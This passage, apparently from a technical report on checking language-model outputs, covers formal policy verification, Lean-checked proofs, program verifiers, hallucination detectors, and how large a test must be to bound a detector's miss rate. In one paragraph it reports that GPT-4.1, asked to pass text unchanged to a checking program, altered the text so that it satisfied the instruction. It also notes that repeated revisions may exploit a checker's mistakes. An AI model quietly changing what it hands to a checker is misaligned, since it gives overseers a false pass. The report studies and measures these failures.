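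An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be improved by abstaining, and they report recall alongside it. They chose it because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any request is to get a wrong approval. That is useful to an operator, but someone reading an approved answer needs to know the precision, which also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong and the error rates were the same as in the test, about 0.6% of the approved answers would be wrong, and the service would approve about 14% of all answers.

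The test also included LINC, an earlier system that translates text into logic for a theorem prover, and SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other answers sampled from a model.

| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Soundness, as Amazon defines it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three of three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
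| Amazon, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% |

Requiring three matching translations instead of one prevented 17 false approvals but lost 148 correct ones, or about nine for each false approval prevented. With a single translation, the service did about as well as three language models that read the document and voted. The solver's logic can't have caused many of the 27 errors, so most of them probably came from translating the policy or the answer. On this test, the agreement requirement seems to have contributed more to the low error rate than the solver did.

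LINC made only one false approval, but it failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases. A single judge with extended thinking approved nearly four times as many valid answers as Amazon's strictest setting, and its precision was only 1.7 points lower. A company that could tolerate one wrong approval in 14 instead of one in 18 might prefer the judge. But the formal method provides the rules that justify each approval, so an auditor can check the reasoning.

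### Repairing answers and policies

A chatbot can often fix an answer that the service doesn't approve. When the verdict is "satisfiable", the service returns one case where the answer is right and one where it is wrong, and the chatbot can use them to add the missing condition. In the park example, it might say that $35.40 is enough only if the visitor buys credits. Three rounds of such revisions raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46% on vetted policies from six businesses, and ten rounds raised it from 10.5% to 23.6% on the unvetted benchmark.

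The service itself judged these revisions, and repeated attempts against one checker may produce answers that exploit its mistakes. Results on the benchmark's 14 questions that can't be answered from the source documents are somewhat reassuring. After up to ten rounds, the service had approved a revised answer to one of these questions, while three language-model judges used in the same procedure had approved answers to nine.

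Translating the answer three times does not protect against a mistake in the policy rules, because the solver checks all three translations against the same rules. An and colleagues describe one such mistake, in the automatic translation of Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The translation turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly promised a refund to a passenger who had been denied boarding, the service returned "impossible" and displayed the two conflicting rules.

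A reviewer can correct that rule by reading the rest of the document, but some problems need a decision from the airline. For example, the policy offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight qualifies.

Several hours of human work on this policy raised the number of valid answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced false approvals from 2 to 0 out of 18. Correcting the rules reduced both kinds of error, whereas a stricter threshold usually reduces false approvals but also approves fewer valid answers. The test was small, though, and the reviewers had already run some of its questions while correcting the policy.

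Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, doubts that people will vet formal rules carefully. The argument is about programmers who use AI to write code and accept its changes by default. The tool Astrogator, for example, asks its user to confirm a formal description of what a program should do. It verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones, so developers still have to deal with the remaining cases. Livshits does not measure how carefully they do so, and a compliance department may well be more careful than a programmer in a hurry. Still, a guarantee based on a vetted policy depends on how well the policy was vetted, so a buyer should ask who vetted it.

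### Machine-checked proofs

The strongest guarantees come from mathematics, where people can write the claim, the definitions and the proof in one formal language, such as Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, no matter who wrote it. A system that releases only what the kernel accepts is therefore sound, even if the model searching for proofs is often wrong. But it can't release a true statement until somebody finds a proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for software, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

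In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP within four hours of each other. The theorem concerns formulas such as the permanent of a square table of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all the products that can be made by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant is the same sum with some plus signs changed to minus signs, and computers can calculate it quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. According to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), Anthropic's proof comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean.

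The kernel has checked every step in those lines, so nobody needs to search them for a logical error. But the kernel can't check whether the formal theorem means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. If the Lean definition of a circuit accidentally left out multiplication, the theorem would be true for a trivial reason, and the kernel would accept its proof. A person has to read the statement and its definitions to rule this out.

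A small detail can make a formal statement false. In some number systems, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, explains that mathematicians need a different formula to separate VP from VNP there. A formal statement that the permanent is hard in every number system would therefore be false, even though Anthropic's theorem covers all of them.

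Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simpler example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A careless Lean version lets a, b and c be any "natural number", but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be harmless, because the kernel would reject any attempted proof of the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may have a proof.

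Sometimes the formal theorem is openly weaker than the paper's. Xena found that in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so. There was a smaller mismatch in OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any algorithm for certain logic puzzles must be. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the Lean proof established a slightly slower algorithm than the paper described, but it was still fast enough to disprove the hypothesis.

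Reading the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it can be a large job. Xena reports that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

A proof in Lean also doesn't guarantee the explanation that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, with its Lean version and found that the two arguments did not correspond. If the Lean statement accurately expresses the theorem, the theorem is still true, but the written proof could contain a false step, a hallucination that the kernel never checked.

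The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a missing check in the kernel, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof.

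Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) takes this as evidence against relying on second checkers, and mentions knowing of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed a different bug in each program, and that the current version of nanoda had already fixed its bug. He seems right about this case, but his reply assumes that users keep both programs up to date.

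Lean now also ships with con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own consistency, but bugs could remain in the compiler that turns it into a working program (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Breitner (2026) in *Riemann con leche*. When several such checkers agree, an undetected kernel bug is a much smaller worry than a misread definition.

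### Program verifiers and language models on the same task

Some questions about software are already formal, because both the program and the property to check have exact definitions. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, compared traditional verifiers with language models on 2,786 such cases from a verification competition. The task in each case was to decide whether a C program has a particular kind of error, such as using memory it has already released. The models worked through each program one function at a time and wrote summaries in English. CPAchecker, a traditional verifier, made no errors but answered "unknown" in 247 cases, while the models answered every case.

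The two kinds of tool are easier to compare if a user releases only the programs a tool declares safe and treats "unknown" as a rejection.

| Tool | Buggy cases declared safe (of 1,266) | Safe cases not declared safe (of 1,520) |
|---|---|---|
| CPAchecker | 0 | 155 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 354 |
| GPT-5.4 | 165 | 230 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85 | 330 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 106 | 424 |

CPAchecker did better than all four models in both columns. It was a complete detector on this test and withheld only a tenth of the safe cases, so answering every case gave the models no advantage for this use. Their answers could still help a developer decide which of the unknown cases to examine first, since Sonnet, for example, reported all but 4 of the 1,266 bugs.

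The competition's scoring rule penalizes wrong answers much more than it rewards correct ones. A tool gains 1 point for finding a bug and 2 for correctly declaring a program safe. It loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a missed bug, and "unknown" scores 0. CPAchecker would score 3,904 on these cases and Sonnet −2,198, so a program that always answered "unknown" would beat Sonnet. More recent models might do better. But CPAchecker had an advantage over a policy checker, because nobody had to translate anything from ordinary language.

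### Checkers that are themselves language models

Many instructions mix exact requirements with ones that no formal language captures well. A program can check the word count in "Write at most 100 words about science in a positive tone", but not the topic or tone. Su and colleagues built their checker, NSVIF, for such instructions. A language model splits an instruction into separate requirements and writes a logical formula that combines them. It also writes a short program to check each exact requirement, while a language model judges each of the others. A solver then combines the results.

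With GPT-4.1 in every role, NSVIF approved 23 of 429 outputs that broke their instructions and rejected 18 of 391 that followed them. GPT-4.1 as a simple judge approved 347 of the 429 and rejected only 2 of the 391. The judge tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them, so a few lines of ordinary code made a large difference.

All 23 false approvals occurred because GPT-4.1 was supposed to pass the text to the checking program unchanged, but instead altered it so that the text satisfied the instruction. The program then correctly approved the altered text. Having ordinary code copy the text should prevent this. The false rejections are harder to eliminate, since 12 of the 18 came from the model's judgements of topic and tone.

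The method also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF did worse than the same model used as a simple judge. The small model misclassified requirements in 508 of the 820 cases, and often wrote programs to check things that programs can't check well. One program tested whether a text was about education by searching only for the word "education".

A different approach borrows from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a verifier questions a more powerful prover. If a false claim has at most a 50% chance of surviving each round of questions, its chance of surviving ten rounds is below 0.1%. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests this approach with language models in both roles. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five smaller claims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges its weakest supporting claim. The system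 releases an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

Sedoc and colleagues state that the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to language models, because a model may lack the knowledge to recognize a false claim. In that case more rounds don't help, since the verifier lacks the same knowledge in every round. Researchers therefore have to measure how well the verdicts work, and the results varied widely. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder set that covers many subjects.

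| Test | Prover and verifier | Answers released | Correct among released | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
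| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

With Sonnet and Haiku, the verdicts were useful on the first test but misleading on the second, where the released answers were less accurate than the withheld ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. With the strongest pair, the released answers were more accurate than the withheld ones, but 41% of the released answers were still wrong.

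Even on GPQA Diamond, a simpler method did at least as well. When Sonnet answered each question eight times and released an answer only if all eight agreed, it released 72% of its answers, and 91.5% of those were correct. A stricter version of the prover–verifier method, which required at least one challenge, released 65% with 89.9% correct, though it needed about six model calls per question instead of eight. The two methods make partly different mistakes. When both released an answer, it was correct 96.3% of the time, but this covered only 54% of the questions.

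Calculating the gap between released and withheld answers requires knowing the correct answers, although Sedoc and colleagues describe a shrinking gap as a warning sign that doesn't. On new questions, a user would see only that the verifier had accepted some answers and rejected others, as it did on both tests. Someone would have to label a sample of accepted and rejected answers to find out whether the verdicts distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

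## Choosing a detector and finding out what it misses

Few companies can write formal rules for everything their chatbot might discuss. For topics without rules, they need a detector that scores how doubtful each claim looks and flags those above a threshold. Every such detector works from limited information, and at any useful threshold it will miss errors that don't show up in that information.

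Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis, in *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*, reviewed 50 studies of detectors that work without a supplied source document. The detectors in 34 of the studies used only text. Those in the other 16 also needed word probabilities or other data from inside the model, which the vendors of the most capable models mostly withhold.

### Agreement between repeated samples

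A model that lacks a fact often gives different answers when someone repeats the question, so SelfCheckGPT samples several more responses and checks whether they support or contradict the original. It needs only the model's text output, but it requires several extra model calls per question.

Wording can vary when the meaning doesn't, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement between meanings. Their method samples about ten answers and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in a group. (The main version weights answers by the model's own probabilities, but simply counting them worked about as well.)

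One of their examples is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?", which a model sometimes answered correctly with KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly with KRAS G12D. If six of ten answers say G12C and four say G12D, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten agree, the entropy is 0, even if they are all wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues say they aim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change with the random seed, and not errors that a model learned from its training data and repeats every time. *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) expresses this distinction as an inequality. The distance between an answer and the truth is at most the distance from the truth to the model's average answer, plus the distance from that average to the answer. Repeated sampling can estimate only the distance from the average, which is zero for a model that always gives the same wrong birth year.

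Sampling can also miss an error that the model makes only some of the time, because every sample may happen to repeat it. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten more samples will all repeat it. Twenty samples reduce this to 12%, but more samples cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. False alarms can occur when correct answers differ in detail. One model, asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and semantic entropy treated these as conflicting answers.

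Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the wording instead of the meaning. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy was a real advance in 2024, but it was tested on models that are now old. We can measure what share of errors this kind of detector catches for one model and one way of sampling, but we can't claim completeness unless the model never gives the same wrong answer consistently.

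### Classifiers on a model's internal states

As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier, usually trained on labelled examples, that learns which hidden states accompany false statements. It needs access to the model's internals, but it can work from a single answer, so it takes little compute to run. It could also catch an error that the model repeats every time, provided the hidden state differs from that of a correct answer. There may be no such difference if the falsehood appeared in the training text as often and as plainly as a fact.

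Probes can get perfect scores on easy tests. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. But a single number computed from the name alone, before the model had processed the question, classified 83% of the questions correctly. The test shows that the model's internal states distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones, but not that a probe would detect a wrong date in an answer about a famous person.

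The larger problem is that probes can fail on new questions. In *DECK* (2026), a probe trained on TriviaQA questions with Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.72 on that question set and 0.44 on another, SelfAware, where its performance was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A replication with four layers of the model gave between 0.43 and 0.63. Farquhar and colleagues had also found that a probe got worse on unfamiliar data, and so had the earlier study of detectors that fail to generalize. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) cites evidence that more varied training data is key to making probes transfer.

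When the questions stay similar, probes can catch more hallucinations than agreement checks. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) tested both on models that choose which software tool to call. The probe caught 73% to 86% of the hallucinated calls, depending on the model. It caught more than the agreement checks did, but a larger share of its flags were false alarms. A catch rate applies only to the model version and kind of question it was measured on, so an operator has to measure it again after an update.

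### Entailment against a source text

An entailment detector takes a claim and a source and estimates whether the source implies the claim. It needs no access to the generator, and it can catch an error even if the generator would repeat it. But it doesn't check whether the source is correct, so even a perfect entailment detector will pass the outdated dose from the hospital leaflet.

If a system promises only that its claims are supported by the source, not that they are true, this isn't a blind spot. Everything needed to judge a claim is in the source, so this family of detectors comes closest to being able to support completeness. Existing tools still fall well short. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) quotes an AUROC of 0.87 for one such detector, AlignScore, and a balanced accuracy of 74% to 77% for another, from the company Vectara. Balanced accuracy is the average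 of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of supported claims passed. A figure of 75% could therefore mean that a detector catches 95% of hallucinations and passes 55% of supported claims, or the reverse.

### Model judges with and without search

The most common approach in the review by Bestetti and colleagues, used in 17 of the 50 studies, is to prompt a language model to act as the detector. In 11 of those 17 studies, the model had no outside evidence and relied on what it had learned in training.

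Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, measured how often a model misses false sentences that it wrote itself. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase 26,803 true sentences and then make a false version of each by changing one key word, such as a musician's country. They then asked the same model which sentences contained misinformation. It caught 21.9% of the false ones when it answered directly and 58.2% when it answered after reasoning step by step. The published precision figures imply that false alarms also rose, from about 4% to about 11% of the true sentences.

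The catch rate was above 80% for geography and companies but below 40% for people and entertainment, and it rose with the subject's Wikipedia page views. Current models contain much more factual knowledge and would probably do better. A judge without search is still weakest on obscure facts, where the generator is also likely to guess.

The other six judges searched the web or a database for evidence about each claim. This helps with obscure facts, but errors in the search results can lead to wrong verdicts. The operator also has to decide whether to flag claims for which the search finds nothing, which causes false alarms on obscure truths, or pass them, which misses obscure falsehoods. An operator using a judge with search can therefore make a promise about claims that a named collection of documents settles, and give a measured miss rate with it, while a judge without search supports only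 a measured rate for the topics in the test.

### Why AUROC does not state a miss rate

Most detector studies report AUROC, which summarizes how well a detector ranks claims across all possible thresholds. Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the single threshold a product uses.

Suppose detector A scores 80% of false claims above every true claim and the other 20% below them all. Detector B scores every false claim above 80% of the true claims and below the other 20%. Both have an AUROC of 0.80. Detector A can catch 80% of false claims with no false alarms, but to catch the rest it has to flag every true claim too. Detector B can catch every false claim while flagging only 20% of true claims.

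Real detectors differ in the same way. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) reports both AUROC and the share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false alarm rate. The table shows two scores for Llama 2 13B on two question sets. Lexical similarity measures how much the wording of repeated answers overlaps.

| Score | Question set | AUROC | Caught at 10% false alarms |
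|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | TriviaQA | 0.867 | 29.6% |
| Lexical similarity | CoQA | 0.891 | 66.2% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.928 | 80.8% |
| Semantic entropy | CoQA | 0.851 | 56.7% |

The detector in the first row has a higher AUROC than the one in the last row but catches only about half as many hallucinations. A buyer who saw only an AUROC of 0.867 would not suspect that the detector misses seven in ten hallucinations.

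In *HalluSAE* (2026), lexical similarity had a higher AUROC than the detector EigenScore (0.64 versus 0.61) but caught fewer hallucinations (59% versus 77%). Part of the difference in catch rate may come from the detectors' thresholds, which is another reason to ask for the false alarm rate alongside the catch rate.

### Fixing an operating point

To get a miss rate, somebody has to choose a threshold and count. The most direct way is to collect labelled hallucinations from the product itself, sort them by score, and set the threshold so that the required share lies above it. A second labelled sample then gives both error rates at that threshold. (The ranking argument behind conformal factuality can turn the first step into a guarantee, as long as future hallucinations resemble the labelled ones.)

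Suppose 5% of claims are false, and a threshold that catches 95% of the false claims also flags 40% of the true ones. The average results per 1,000 claims are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| True claims | 380 | 570 | 950 |

The detector raises 380 false alarms and catches 47.5 hallucinations, or eight false alarms per catch. If it filters the output, only 0.44% of the released claims are false, but the system withholds 43% of the model's claims. The threshold in the report's first example caught 90% of hallucinations and flagged 10% of true claims. If both thresholds belong to the same detector, switching from that threshold to this one catches 2.5 more hallucinations and raises 285 more false alarms, or 114 for each extra hallucination caught.

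This detector is fairly strong by published standards. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, its operating point corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 in the original study. Under the same assumption, a detector at that level would have to flag about 69% of correct answers to catch 95% of wrong ones.

Many studies choose the threshold that maximizes F1, a single score that combines precision and recall. When hallucinations are common, this can select a threshold that flags everything. If a share π of the samples are hallucinations, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.8 when π is two thirds. In the six test conditions in *DECK* where about two thirds or more of the samples were hallucinations, no other threshold had a higher F1 than flagging everything. Such a threshold is complete because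 it misses no hallucinations, but it is useless because it also flags every correct answer. It is better to decide how many misses or false alarms are acceptable for the product and report the resulting rate of the other error.

### What happened when researchers repeated the tests

Many studies label an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE score, which measures how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer, is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answers longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. With these labels, a detector that only measures length will appear to detect hallucinations.

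The paper relabelled the answers with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and some scores fell sharply. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584 and that of semantic entropy from 0.836 to 0.729. The paper reports the perplexity drop as 45.9%, which is relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score, it is 31%. But with Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores of both methods rose slightly.

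A crude detector that used only the average length of several sampled answers did surprisingly well under the new labels. With Mistral it scored 0.713, close to semantic entropy at 0.732 and well above perplexity at 0.635. With Llama it scored 0.721, below both other methods. This baseline takes almost no effort to add to a test, and a detector that can't beat it is hard to justify. The new labels also had errors. People checked 200 of the answers, many of them chosen because the two labelling methods disagreed, and found that about a quarter of those the judge had called wrong were not wrong.

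*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison that year, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with the same prompts, answers and labels. The table gives the range of AUROC across four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | What it uses | Question answering | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | the model's own estimate | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.50–0.69 |
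| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | repeated samples | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | repeated samples and probabilities | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.60–0.63 (two models) |
| Perplexity | word probabilities | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.66–0.83 |
| SAPLMA | hidden states, with labels | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.86–0.93 |
| MIND | hidden states, without human labels | 0.75–0.78 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.59–0.67 | 0.88–0.92 |

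Semantic entropy did much worse here than in 2024. The two results don't contradict each other, because the new test used five samples instead of ten, different models, and many more kinds of question, including multiple choice. But they show that an AUROC from one setting is a poor guide to the AUROC in another. Perplexity, which needs no extra samples, beat semantic entropy on question answering with all four models.

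The two probes did best overall, but SAPLMA had an advantage it may not have in a product. Li, Fang and colleagues split each dataset into training and test parts, so SAPLMA trained on the same kind of question it was tested on. No detector in the table exceeded 0.70 on summaries. Other probes in the comparison did worse than perplexity, so access to hidden states didn't guarantee a good result.

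*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods on 12 open models and reached a harsher conclusion. Most established detectors did little better than guessing once the tests controlled for how the benchmarks were built. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and the paper's own method, DRIFT, which are both probes trained on labels. The paper also built a detector that used only the similarity of texts, with no access to the model, and it scored almost perfectly on widely used benchmarks. In many benchmarks, a language model wrote the false answers on request, so a detector may be able to recognize the style of a planted falsehood without judging its truth.

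In both comparisons, probes are the strongest option for someone with labels and access to the model. For everyone else, the published evidence is a poor guide to which detector will work best, and a test on the product's own data is more useful. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) adds that an overall AUROC can hide greater drawbacks on some kinds of question than on others, so the test should report results for each kind separately.

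### Kinds of error that an average hides

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026), a study of financial summaries, shows how much a detector's miss rate can depend on the kind of error. Li and Liu tested Mistral 7B and versions of it that they had trained further on financial text. Their detector used fixed rules to look for figures and trends that appeared in a summary but not in its source. To check it, two people labelled the summaries in a 50-sample validation set covering several models.

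| Kind of error | Example | Hallucinations missed | Clean outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 1 of 88 (1.1%) | 7 of 54 (13.0%) |
| Figure without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 34 of 73 (46.6%) | 2 of 53 (3.8%) |
| Implied trend or state | "maintained stable debt levels" | 16 of 35 (45.7%) | 9 of 75 (12.0%) |

A company that tested only for invented currency amounts would conclude that the detector was nearly complete. The pooled miss rate for all three kinds is 26%, which doesn't reflect the rate for any one of them.

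Of the 34 figures without a currency that the detector missed, 32 came from summaries of sources that contained no absolute amounts. In the main experiment, the detector had found no errors of this kind in any model's summaries of such sources. Only the human labels showed that the models did make these errors and the detector had missed them.

These percentages are rough because the sample was small and Li and Liu excluded every output on which the two people disagreed, which removed 8 outputs for overt errors and 40 for implied ones. If those outputs were also hard for the detector, its true miss rate on implied claims could be higher than 45.7%. The detector was also simple, and a good entailment model might catch many of the figures that its rules missed. But any detector can have a gap like this, and the way to find it is to have people label outputs that the detector passed, sorted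 by kind of error.

### A guarantee against false alarms

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli offer a detector with a statistical guarantee, but it is easy to mistake which error the guarantee covers. The detector combines several scores by multiple testing, a set of statistical techniques for drawing one conclusion from many tests. It assesses prompts rather than individual claims, judging whether each prompt is likely to make the model hallucinate.

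The method starts with a calibration set of prompts that the model answers correctly. For a new prompt, it turns each score into a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration prompts with a score at least as suspicious, so a lower p-value is more suspicious. It then sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and flags the prompt if any of them is at or below its own cut-off. With four scores and a target of 10% false alarms, the cut-offs are about 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%, before a small correction for the size of the calibration set.

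Suppose the four p-values are 2%, 2.8%, 3.1% and 30%. The first two are above their cut-offs, but the third is below its cut-off of 3.6%, so the method flags the prompt. It does so because three scores are moderately suspicious, though none would have been enough alone. The cut-offs are strict enough to allow for scores that depend on one another.

With a large enough calibration set, the false alarm rate is very likely to be at most 10%, but the miss rate has no such limit. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli write that the share of hallucinations caught "cannot be theoretically guaranteed", because the method does not describe how hallucinated prompts score. The calibration set contains only safe prompts, and limiting misses would require labelled hallucinations, just as the detector in the second version of the learning game required labelled falsehoods. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise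 "a proven error rate of 10%", referring only to false alarms, for a detector that misses most hallucinations.

In their experiments with four models, the combined method caught 57% to 71% of the hallucinated prompts on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 82% to 91% on TriviaQA. They chose the cut-offs empirically to give a 10% false-alarm rate, because 1,000 calibration prompts were too few for a strong guarantee.

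The labeling rule probably makes these results look better than they should. A prompt counted as safe only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers resembled the reference according to ROUGE, so a prompt with ten right and ten wrong answers counted as hallucinated. The four scores measure this kind of disagreement. Prompts that produce the same wrong answer every time are harder to detect with these scores, and a single catch rate doesn't show how many of those they missed.

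### When combining detectors helps

The combined method mainly protected against choosing a bad score. On TriviaQA with Llama 2, it caught 86.5% of errors, while lexical similarity alone caught 29.6%. But the best single score caught 85.4%, and on CoQA, for every model, at least one single score beat the combination. All four scores come from the same sampled answers, so none can reveal an error that the model repeats in every sample.

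The benefit of adding a second detector depends on how many of the first one's misses it catches. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of hallucinations and flag 10% of true claims, and the system flags a claim if either detector does. The pair misses only 4% of hallucinations if the detectors' misses are independent, but still misses 20% if both miss the same ones. If their false alarms are independent, the системы false alarm rate rises to 19%. When 5% of claims are hallucinations and both kinds of error are independent, the pair catches 8 more hallucinations per 1,000 claims than one detector would, but raises about 85 more false alarms. If the detectors miss the same hallucinations, the system can raise those extra false alarms without catching any more hallucinations.

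Detectors from different families are more likely to miss different errors because they use different information. An entailment detector can catch an error that the model repeats every time, if the source contradicts it or leaves it out. An agreement check can catch an unstable answer on a subject that the source doesn't cover. Both miss an error that the model repeats consistently and the source also contains, so even together they cannot be complete if the goal is to catch every false statement.

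The useful test of a second detector is to run it on labelled hallucinations that the first one passed, because the two detectors' catch rates and AUROCs don't show how much their misses overlap. For the financial detector, these would be the 34 figures it missed. An entailment model that caught only 3 of them would add little except false alarms, but one that caught 30 would be worth adding even if its overall score were mediocre.

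## How large and how well labelled a test must be

A detector that misses one hallucination in ten has a 12% chance of catching 20 in a row, so a perfect score on 20 hallucinations is weak evidence of completeness. A finite test can only put an upper limit on the miss rate, at a stated level of confidence, and can't show that the rate is zero. The limit depends on how many hallucinations the test contains and on whether the labels are right.

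### What a test with no misses shows

Suppose a detector misses a share m of all hallucinations, and a test contains n hallucinations drawn independently from actual use. The chance that the detector catches all n is (1 − m)^n, or roughly e^(−mn) when m is small. This chance is about 5% when mn is 3. So if the detector catches all n, a tester can be 95% confident that its miss rate, m, is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

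| Recall to be supported | Hallucinations needed, with none missed | Outputs to label at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | about 3,000 |
| 99% | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 150,000 |

The numbers in the last column are so large because nobody knows in advance which outputs are hallucinated, so someone has to label them all. At two minutes each, labelling 150,000 outputs would take 5,000 hours.

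Even a detector that meets the claimed standard will often fail the test. One with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half of what a 99.9% claim allows, would catch all 2,995 hallucinations only 22% of the time. If the tester decides beforehand to allow one miss, the test needs about 4,740 hallucinations. The rule also assumes that the hallucinations are drawn independently. If a chatbot gives the same wrong refund period in 500 conversations, a detector will probably catch all 500 or none, so they provide little more evidence than a single hallucination.

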